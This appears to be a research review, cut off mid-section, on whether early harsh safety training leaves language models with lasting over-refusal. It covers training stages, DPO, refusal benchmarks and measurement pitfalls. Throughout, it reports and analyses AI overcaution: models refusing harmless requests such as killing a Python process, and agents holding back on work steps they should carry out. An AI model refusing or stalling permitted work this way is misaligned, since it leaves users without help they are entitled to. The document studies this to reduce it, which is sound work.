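# Does early harsh safety training leave lasting over-refusal in language models?

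## The question and the training methods behind it

Over-refusal is a language model's full or partial refusal of a harmless request. It is a side effect of safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers also call it false refusal or exaggerated safety. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals of harmful requests, then asked it how to blow up a balloon. It replied that it could not give information on anything that might cause harm or damage, and it gave nearly the same reply when asked how to blow up a house. The balloon question is a seemingly harmful prompt, which is a harmless request that shares words or form with a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process (stop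 a running program).

Recent models still over-refuse. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection states that its model Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it failed to properly help with nearly one harmless request in five.

To improve the second figure, a developer has to know which part of training produced it. Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that the previous stage left behind. If the last stage determines how cautious the model is, the developer only has to add seemingly harmful prompts with proper answers to that stage and run it again. If the caution comes from an early stage and survives everything after it, the developer may have to redo that stage and all that was built on it. *Olmo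 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 32 billion weights trained on 1,024 processors, the early stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

The question is whether harsh safety training early on makes a model cautious in a way that later helpfulness training can't easily undo, or whether the model's final behaviour depends mainly on the total mix of training data and on which data came last. No study has yet tested exactly this. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on different stages of training.

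### Where safety data enters training

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on nearly six trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage that uses selected material such as mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet had its main training in following instructions or refusing requests.

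Many developers add safety data only after this point, but they can add it earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used three methods during pretraining. They rewrote harmful web text to explain the danger, turned the most harmful passages into dialogues in which an assistant declines, and scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model learns to associate the marker with such text. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead added about 200 million tokens of safety material during midtraining, combined with general reasoning tasks.

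Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by raising the probability it assigns to each token. In refusal training, the safety part of SFT, they pair harmful prompts with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues mixed 1,000 such pairs into 20,000 ordinary examples, and two of their three models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that look harmful also rose above 20%.

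In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The scoring system is often a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training on the score alone can lead the model to write text that scores well but that people don't like, so developers commonly keep the model close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before the RL stage began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β (beta) times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

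RL trains models for safety through the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, OpenAI) defines the reward for a safety-related prompt as $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is the helpfulness of the answer and $s$ is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal of a harmless question has $s = 1$ but a low $h$, so its reward is also low.

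Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective as RL with a reference model but needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers during training. It works from a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The loss rests on a quantity $m$, which measures how far the model has come to favour an answer since the stage began:

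$$m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs in the dataset.

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer to it. Given $x$, the model in training, which has weights $\theta$, produces $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the reference model produces it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The developer chooses the positive constant $\beta$.

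At the start the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 for every answer and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between $m(y_w)$ and $m(y_l)$. To bring the loss on a pair down to about 0.13, the gap must reach 20 if β is 0.1 and 40 if β is 0.05, so a lower β lets the model move further from its reference.

For safety, the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected one complies. The source of the refusal matters. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers first used refusals written by humans, which were very improbable under their SFT model. Training on these inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. The developers then switched to refusals that the SFT model had produced under a special instruction, which avoided both effects.

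The choice of reference model can also affect whether caution lasts. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) ran DPO for safety and then for helpfulness, following the common practice of using the safety-trained model as the reference for the second round. The loss in that round therefore discourages the model from moving far from its cautious starting point. This penalty may explain some of the safety that persists in such an experiment, and using a reference model from before the safety round might give a different result.

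Each training stage can undo part of what an earlier one did. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the smaller Olmo 3 model through its releases. On one set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after SFT. It rose after DPO and was 3.9% after RL. These figures don't show how the model's responses to harmless requests changed.

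### What "harsh" and "lasting" mean

The hypothesis is that a model given harsh safety training before helpfulness training ends up refusing more harmless requests than it would have if it had received the same data, in the same amounts, in a different order. Sam and colleagues describe the intuitions about timing for pretraining. Safety training may stay superficial if it comes too late, so that later fine-tuning removes it, but starting too early may constrain a model before it has learned the basic structure of language. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that final safety behaviour can depend heavily on the later SFT data, which would leave little room for earlier training to have a lasting effect.

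"Harsh" can refer to the share of refusal data. Lu, Xu and colleagues used just under 5%. Larger recipes use similar shares of safety data. The SFT data in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) contained 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations (7%), and its DPO data contained 26,000 among 270,000 pairs (just under 10%). These two percentages are upper limits on the share of refusals, since safety data can also include other responses. For example, Nvidia's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) balances unsafe prompts with safe ones.

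"Harsh" can also refer to the size of the penalty. Take a simple scoring rule that gives 1 for helping with a harmless request, 0 for any refusal and $-c$ for helping with a harmful one. If a model puts the probability of harm at $p$, its expected score for answering is $(1-p) - cp$, so it does better to refuse whenever $p$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$. That threshold is one half when $c = 1$ and one in ten when $c = 9$. A heavier penalty thus produces over-refusal even in a model that follows its score perfectly, as long as it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones with certainty. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, is milder because it deducts in proportion to the severity of the violation and gives a useless refusal almost no credit. SFT and DPO have no explicit penalty of this sort, but the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and, in DPO, the value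 of β have a comparable effect.

The third meaning is uniformity, or giving the same blanket refusal whatever the request. Kim and Kim isolated it by holding the number of safety examples at 256 and changing only the form of the answers. When each answer opened with a stock refusal followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the prompts that only seemed harmful in one test set. When they deleted the stock sentence and kept the reason, it complied with 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The share of safety data was the same in both runs, so uniformity can produce over-refusal without more safety data. Some developers already vary their refusals. In the training data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, answers to prompts about self-harm point to suicide-prevention helplines, and GPT-5 was trained to choose between a full answer, a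 safe partial answer and a refusal that offers alternatives.

"Lasting" is just as loosely defined. The most obvious claim is that over-refusal remains after a fixed amount of later training. This is easy to check, but almost any behavior survives ten steps of contrary training and few would survive a million, so the result depends on the amount chosen.

A weaker claim is that later training can remove the over-refusal, but that this takes more training than it would in a model without early harsh safety training. The test is to count the training steps each model needs to reach a given rate of over-refusal. Both models should start at the same rate but have reached it by different routes, because a model that starts at 40% has further to go than one that starts at 10%, whatever its history.

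The weakest claim is that behaviour recovers fully but a latent trace still affects the network's internals or how fast it learns later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that something like this can happen. In that study, copies of one partly pretrained model each received a different final portion of pretraining text, followed by the same SFT. The copies then scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. After identical DPO for general helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last trained on web text and by 24.0 in the copy that had last trained on safety text. The difference came from pretraining text rather than harsh penalties, but ordinary tests after SFT would have missed it.

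### The ideal test

An experiment that could settle the question would train four copies of a single base model. Released chat models are a poor starting point because they have already had safety training, as had all four models that Plaut trained further. The first copy gets the harsh safety data and then the helpfulness data. The second gets the same datasets in reverse order. The third is a control that gets neutral data in place of the harsh data, so that its training is equally long. The fourth gets the two datasets shuffled together, which shows the effect of the combined data apart from its order.

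For a fair comparison, both stages need the same learning rate schedule, because if the rate falls over the whole run, the first stage moves the weights further whatever it contains. If the method is DPO, every copy must use the same rule for choosing the reference model, and the experiment is worth running under more than one rule. The researchers must test harmful requests as well as harmless ones, since a model that answers everything has no over-refusal.

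An invented example shows why the reversed run is necessary. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests each model refuses under three possible outcomes.

| Training history | Only the mix matters | The last stage counts most | The early stage leaves a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh safety stage alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Harsh safety, then helpfulness | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Helpfulness, then harsh safety | 16 | 30 | 9 |
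| Neutral data, then helpfulness (control) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Persistence is the fraction of the first training stage's effect that remains after a second, opposing stage. The harsh stage raised over-refusal by 36 points (40, compared with 4 for the control), and 12 of those points remain after helpfulness training (16, compared with 4), so persistence is one third in every column. An experimenter who tested only the harsh-first model, a model given the harsh stage alone, and the control would report the same lasting over-refusal in all three worlds.

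The two middle rows differ only in the order of training, so any difference between their results is an order effect. The first column shows no order effect. Its extra 12 points come from including the refusal data at all, so moving that data would not help. In the second column, order matters a good deal, but harsh training does more harm when it comes last, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Only the third column shows the same refusals causing more over-refusal when they come first, with a difference of 7 points.

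Whether the 7-point gap is meaningful depends on how much results vary between seeds, which set the order of examples and other random details of a run. With three seeds per training order and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, and the gap is nearly three times that. If the standard deviation is 6, the standard error doubles, and the third column becomes hard to distinguish from the first.

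The researchers can then use the same models to test the weaker senses of "lasting". They continue the helpfulness training until the harsh-first model refuses as few harmless requests as the control, and record how many steps this takes. Then they train both models on the same small set of refusal data. If over-refusal returns faster in the harsh-first model, the early training had left a trace even though the model's behaviour had recovered.

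## How over-refusal is measured

To compare a model that had harsh safety training early with one that had it late, researchers measure the percentage of harmless requests each model refuses. That percentage depends on which requests they pick and how they decide whether an answer is a refusal. Either choice can change it by far more than the 7-point gap in the invented example above.

Models refuse very few ordinary questions, so researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that seem harmful. They collect these prompts in several ways.

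### The test sets

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words that also have a harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others ask what an alarming word means, or about violence in a video game. To detect models that simply answer everything, they also made 200 unsafe prompts by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

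To build *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each one into five that sound dangerous but aren't. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including one asking for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered. Newer models answer most of them, so Cui and colleagues also released OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of just over 1,000 prompts that several leading models of the time had refused.

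In a check against expert labels, the voting accepted 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of toxic ones. If a tenth of the rewrites were toxic, which Cui and colleagues treat as an upper limit, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than all of OR-Bench-Hard. Because OR-Bench-Hard is made up of prompts that several models refused, it will tend to collect the harmful ones, and some refusals on it may be correct. This is a bigger problem for absolute scores than for a comparison of two training orders, where both models face the same mislabelled prompts.

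An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, wrote a program to generate prompts that seem harmful but aren't, such as "How to kill a mosquito". It builds each prompt token by token, favouring fluent text that makes a chosen open model likely to begin its reply with a refusal. They labelled the results by hand, and their set, PHTest, has 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 controversial ones. A prompt is controversial if its harmfulness is debatable or if there is a real chance that the user means harm. An and colleagues call refusing a harmless prompt a bug, but refusing a controversial one may just reflect the developer's policy, so only the harmless prompts give a clean measure of over-refusal.

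For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write seemingly harmful prompts while another judged whether they were really unsafe. They kept prompts that at least one model in a pool refused, and human annotators then picked those that a model could answer safely given enough context. The resulting FalseReject-Test has about 1,100 prompts in 44 categories, and the rest of the collection is training data. A fixed group of models refused an average of 40% of FalseReject prompts, 14% of PHTest, 12% of XSTest and 6% of the full OR-Bench.

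CoCoNot also covers requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, such as being unable to carry them out, and similar requests that it should answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used 149 of CoCoNot's harmless prompts.

### Scoring the answers

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", but this makes obvious mistakes. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, the search counted the reply as a refusal because it began with condolences. The phrase list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", which can appear in any helpful answer, so human reviewers checked the results.

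Many researchers instead have a second model read the request and the answer and choose a label. This method handles varied wording better, but the second model has also had safety training and may refuse to label some answers. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the most unsafe answers that Röttger and colleagues gave it.

The measured refusal rate depends on how answers are labelled. Röttger and colleagues separate full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. When they asked Llama 2, an older Meta model, about killing time at an airport, it declined to suggest anything harmful and then listed ways to pass the time, which they counted as a partial refusal. Human annotators found that this model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38.0% of the safe XSTest prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, a total of 59.6%. Phrase matching gave a total of 48.4%, and GPT-4 as judge gave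 36.0%, mostly because it labelled few answers as partial refusals.

Newer models show that the error can go in either direction. In August 2026 Jordan put 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models, and counted an answer as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, since the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because it words its refusals conversationally. The gap between the two models is 26 points by one method and 9 by the other. (These rates include some harmful prompts, so they aren't over-refusal rates.)

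The judges also make mistakes. Jordan labelled 100 responses by hand, mostly difficult ones. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and Jordan agreed with the judges on 81 of those 89. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the response a refusal or partial refusal, while Jordan labelled it an answer.

Phrase matching is especially risky in a study of lasting over-refusal, because helpfulness training changes how a model words its answers. If that training teaches the model to decline in a friendly, conversational way, phrase matching will miss those refusals, and over-refusal will seem to have disappeared even though the model still refuses. Researchers should use the same judge at every stage of training and check a sample of answers by hand.

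Researchers also need to decide how to treat partial answers. Zhang and colleagues report a Useful Safety Rate, which counts a safe partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, complied with 87.5% of FalseReject-Test prompts but scored 99.7% on this measure, so nearly all of its shortfall came from partial answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of alignment data in pretraining, uses a stricter rule that counts both direct and indirect refusals as over-refusal. Early harsh training might leave a model that hedges and holds back detail without refusing outright. This effect would show up under the stricter rule but not in the Useful Safety Rate, so it is safest to report full and partial refusals separately.

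### Where a refusal comes from

A commercial AI service can refuse a request in three places. An input classifier, separate from the main model, can block the request before or while the model writes an answer. The model can write a refusal. An output filter can withhold an answer after the model has written it.

Jordan used the status codes that each service returns to distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Counting every failure to answer as a refusal would give a rate of 23.6%, with nearly three quarters of it coming from the classifier. Across all 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794 of those sent to Opus 5 and the model refused 790, while GPT-5 mini had no blocks. Output filters accounted for only four recorded cases in nearly 46,000 conversations.

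A classifier's refusals don't show how the model was trained, because a company can replace the classifier without retraining the model. Without status codes, it is hard to tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, and outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models. Changing the standing instructions moved the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models tested by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the Anthropic refusals come from the service rather than the model's weights. That is plausible, but a model trained to give one blanket refusal could produce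 the same pattern, and such training is one meaning of "harsh" in this report.

Training experiments on open models mostly avoid the difficulty, because researchers run the weights themselves and no filter is present unless they add one.

### Current scores

The table gives Jordan's results for refusals written by the models themselves, as a percentage of all prompts in each set. It leaves out blocked requests.

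| Test set (harmless prompts) | Prompts | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 sol | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| PHTest, harmless part | 2,027 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 | 19.3 | 9.9 | 32.8 | 7.0 | 25.9 |
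| FalseReject-Test | 1,187 | 15.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 45.2 | 15.2 | 36.7 |

XSTest and CoCoNot are saturated for these models. A score of 0.4% on XSTest means the model refused one prompt out of 250, which leaves almost no room to detect a difference. Two versions of such a model, one with harsh early safety training and one without, could each refuse one XSTest prompt and still differ by ten percentage points on FalseReject-Test.

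XSTest can also mislead when scores are well above zero. According to An and colleagues, it showed no improvement from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, even though refusals on the harmless part of PHTest fell from 70% for Claude 2.1 to 44% for Haiku and 34% for Sonnet. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measures how well fixed tests' rankings of models match rankings from newly generated prompts, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The coefficient was 0.60 for OR-Bench and −0.16 for XSTest.

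XSTest is still informative for small models in training experiments. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The model's XSTest refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. If helpfulness training then brings the rate close to zero, it can hide any remaining tendency to refuse. Researchers who have the weights can still measure the probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal, which can change even when the model never refuses. An and colleagues found this probability informative in Llama 2, where it was usually higher for harmful XSTest prompts than for harmless ones.

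A model that rarely over-refuses single questions may still over-refuse in other settings. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models acting as agents go ahead with a step in a work task or hold back. The 30 model configurations tested held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back.

### Over-refusal and safety together

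*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 open models. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (hateful and neutral statements about social groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless text openings taken from Wikipedia). A judge model labelled each of more than seven million answers as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer.

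This rate and the over-refusal rate had a correlation of −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that they are effectively independent. On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the toxic ones.

This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. The results differ partly because Airavata is an extreme outlier. Without it, the correlation in the audit's OR-Bench figures is about −0.4, so models that refuse more harmless prompts do tend to give fewer unsafe answers, though the trade-off looks loose. The measures also differ, since a model can answer a toxic prompt safely without refusing it.

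Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal habits are stable within model families, which they take as a sign that training after pretraining matters more than a network's design. Their OR-Bench figures support this only weakly. Llama-2-7B refused 10.4% of harmless prompts and Llama-3-8B refused 11.1%, but Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.7%. Successive releases also differ in their data and much else, so comparing them can't separate the effect of early harsh training from that of the final mix.

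In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, two judge models from different companies gave almost perfectly correlated over-refusal rates (0.99), but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. The choice of judge therefore matters fairly little when comparing over-refusal between models. The audit's absolute over-refusal rates on XSTest may be too low, however. Every one is a whole multiple of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, the 4.2% they give for Llama-3-8B should be 7.6%.

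### How many prompts are enough

Suppose that the control model from the earlier example refuses 4% of harmless requests and the harsh-first model refuses 6%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

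where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the 5% and 80% targets. With 0.04 and 0.06 this gives $7.84 \times 0.0948 / 0.0004$, or about 1,860 prompts. With only 250 prompts each, the researchers would detect the difference less than one time in five. Higher rates need larger samples, and telling 20% from 22% takes about 6,500 prompts.

Giving both models the same prompts greatly reduces the number needed, because only the prompts on which the models differ affect the comparison. If the harsh-first model alone refuses 3% of the prompts and the control alone refuses 1%, the sum in square brackets becomes $0.03 + 0.01 - 0.02^2 = 0.0396$, and about 780 prompts are enough. OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject-Test and the harmless part of PHTest are all larger than that, but OR-Bench often has several rewrites of the same original, which add less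 information than the same number of unrelated prompts.

The calculation covers only chance variation in which prompts are in the test. Adding prompts won't reduce the variation between seeds, so the researchers still have to repeat the training with different seeds.

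## How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Researchers can see over-refusal develop by testing a model repeatedly while it trains. Lu and colleagues did this with three base models, which they trained on their mixture of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, following a recipe from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). By the end of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 27% of the safe XSTest prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 34% and Llama-3-8B refused 21%.

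### Over-refusal during a single run

Refusals of harmful and seemingly harmful prompts rose together during training. Lu and colleagues also tracked a refusal probability, the sum of the model's probabilities for a fixed list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of the run for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. The sum is somewhat inflated because the list contains both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts with the same words, so some refusals count twice. It is still a reasonable way to follow one model over time.

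If the early rise faded before the run ended, that would be weak evidence against lasting caution. Lu and colleagues place the 10% in the early and middle phases, which suggests that it fell later, but they don't give a final value. The figure also comes from one prompt in the smallest model, and the probability for that prompt changed only slightly in the two larger models. However, the smallest model's average probability over 300 ordinary prompts rose sharply. That model answered nearly all seemingly harmful prompts at the start and 73% at the end, with no sign of a recovery.

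The refusals and ordinary examples were mixed together throughout training, so the model never went through a harsh stage followed by a helpful one. Even if its early caution disappeared completely, that would show only that such caution can disappear while 95% of the data trains the model to answer.

### Why one refusal affects other prompts

Lu and colleagues explain the spillover by asking how one training step on a harmful prompt $x$, with a refusal $y$, changes the model's answer to a different prompt $x'$. They look only at the first token of the answer, since it largely determines whether the rest is a refusal. For a small step,

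$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the left side is the change in the log-probability of every possible first token. The right side is easiest to read from right to left.

$G$ is the error on the training example. It has one entry per token, equal to the probability the model gave that token minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the refusal starts with "I" and the model gave "I" a probability of 5%, the entry for "I" is −0.95, and it shrinks to −0.05 once the probability reaches 95%.

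$K$ measures how strongly a correction on $x$ affects $x'$. A network computes a raw score for each token before it produces probabilities, and the gradient of a score lists how much the score would change if each weight changed slightly. $K$ multiplies the gradients for $x'$ by those for $x$. If the scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, $K$ is large, and a step that makes refusal more likely for $x$ also makes it more likely for $x'$. If they depend on different weights, $K$ is close to zero and the step barely affects $x'$. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

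To measure this similarity, Lu and colleagues took 25 harmful and 25 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary prompts. They divided the size of $K$ for each pair by its size when $x'$ is paired with itself. The similarity between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was high at the start of safety training and stayed about the same to the end. Lu and colleagues conclude that the base model acquired this similarity in pretraining and that refusal training spreads to seemingly harmful prompts because of it.

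If they are right, early refusal training can cause over-refusal without altering the network in any special way, because the similarity that spreads refusals from harmful prompts to harmless ones already exists. The formula may also explain why refusals of ordinary prompts rise early and fall later. The error $G$ on the refusal examples shrinks as the model learns them, so they affect it most near the beginning, while the much more numerous ordinary examples continue to train it to answer. The similarity should also work in reverse, so teaching a model to answer harmless prompts that seem harmful should make it somewhat more willing to answer harmful ones.

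The size of $K$ measures how strongly two prompts are connected, but not whether a training step moves them in the same direction. Lu and colleagues also had to estimate it from only a few likely tokens and part of the network's weights.

Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. The spread of refusal therefore depends partly on how a request is phrased, and a harmless request phrased like the training examples can resemble them more than a harmful request phrased differently.

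### Separating the prompts before safety training

If similarity causes the spillover, reducing it before the model learns to refuse should prevent much of the over-refusal. Lu and colleagues tested this with a short extra training stage called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR). It uses 250 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, without answers. The training adjusts the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally for a prompt) at a middle layer, making them more similar for prompts in the same group and less similar for prompts in different groups. The pairs that are hardest to tell apart get the largest corrections. Later layers stay frozen. The stage takes less than a minute, and the usual safety training, which takes about 20 minutes, follows.

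The table compares three procedures. The second adds the same 250 XSTest prompts, with proper answers, to the ordinary safety training. OKTest is a set of 300 harmless prompts built around alarming words. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and people then reviewed them.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench-Hard, refused (%) | OKTest, refused (%) | Harmful prompts, safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 28 | 25 | 72 |
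| | Standard with XSTest prompts | 31 | 24 | 77 |
| | DCR, then standard | 17 | 14 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 66 | 13 | 95 |
| | Standard with XSTest prompts | 47 | 15 | 95 |
| | DCR, then standard | 29 | 6 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 41 | 11 | 93 |
| | Standard with XSTest prompts | 41 | 13 | 91 |
| | DCR, then standard | 15 | 8 | 91 |

DCR cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by about half or more in the two larger models and lowered safety by at most two points. It also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, from 45% to 39%. The refusal rates come from phrase matching, but with GPT-5.1 as judge, DCR still cut the small model's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 35% to 20%. Lu and colleagues report two different refusal rates for the same model and settings, 17% in their main results and 7% in their tests of different DCR settings.

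The results support the similarity explanation less directly than they seem to. Lu and colleagues' proof that pushing activations apart must reduce $K$ is invalid because they infer $a \le c$ from $a \le b$ and $b \ge c$. They measured a large drop in $K$ between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts after DCR, but the seemingly harmful prompts came from XSTest and had all been used in DCR training. The lower refusal rates on other test sets are better evidence that the separation carries over to new prompts.

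DCR also shows that a very short early stage can affect behaviour after several hundred steps of later training, which counts against the idea that only the last stage matters. But this early stage made the model less prone to over-refuse, so the result isn't evidence that early caution lasts. DCR differs from the second procedure in both training method and timing, so comparing them isn't a clean test of order. A cleaner test would run the contrastive stage both before and after safety training.

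### The amount of refusal training

Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of refusals by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary ones, so safety data made up between 0.5% and 9% of the total. The first 100 made harmful answers less common, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to make them much less common. With 2,000, their version of LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The standard error is large, about 7 percentage points, because there were so few prompts, but over-refusal grew as they added safety data.

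Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model scored 79.65 without safety examples and 79.33 with 2,000 of them. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that look harmful. Lu and colleagues' second procedure partly tests that idea. Adding 250 such prompts reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard in only one of three models.

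Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, tested a much wider range of mixtures, training Llama-3.2-1B on anything from no safety data to only safety data. Their false refusal figure on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% at a share of one tenth, 84% at four tenths and 97% with only safety data, though it fell from 86% to 81% between five and seven tenths. The starting value is odd, because a model trained on no safety data should not refuse 63% of harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues describe the figure as a precision, which is not the usual refusal rate, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. More safety data also meant less ordinary data, so the study can't separate the effect of extra refusals from that of missing helpful examples.

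DPO produces over-refusal too, but some models need far more of it than others before this happens. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, further trained four released chat models on harmful requests, most of them wrapped in jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). In each pair, the rejected answer was an unsafe one the model had given, and the preferred answer was a safe one from another company's model. The main training data contained no harmless requests.

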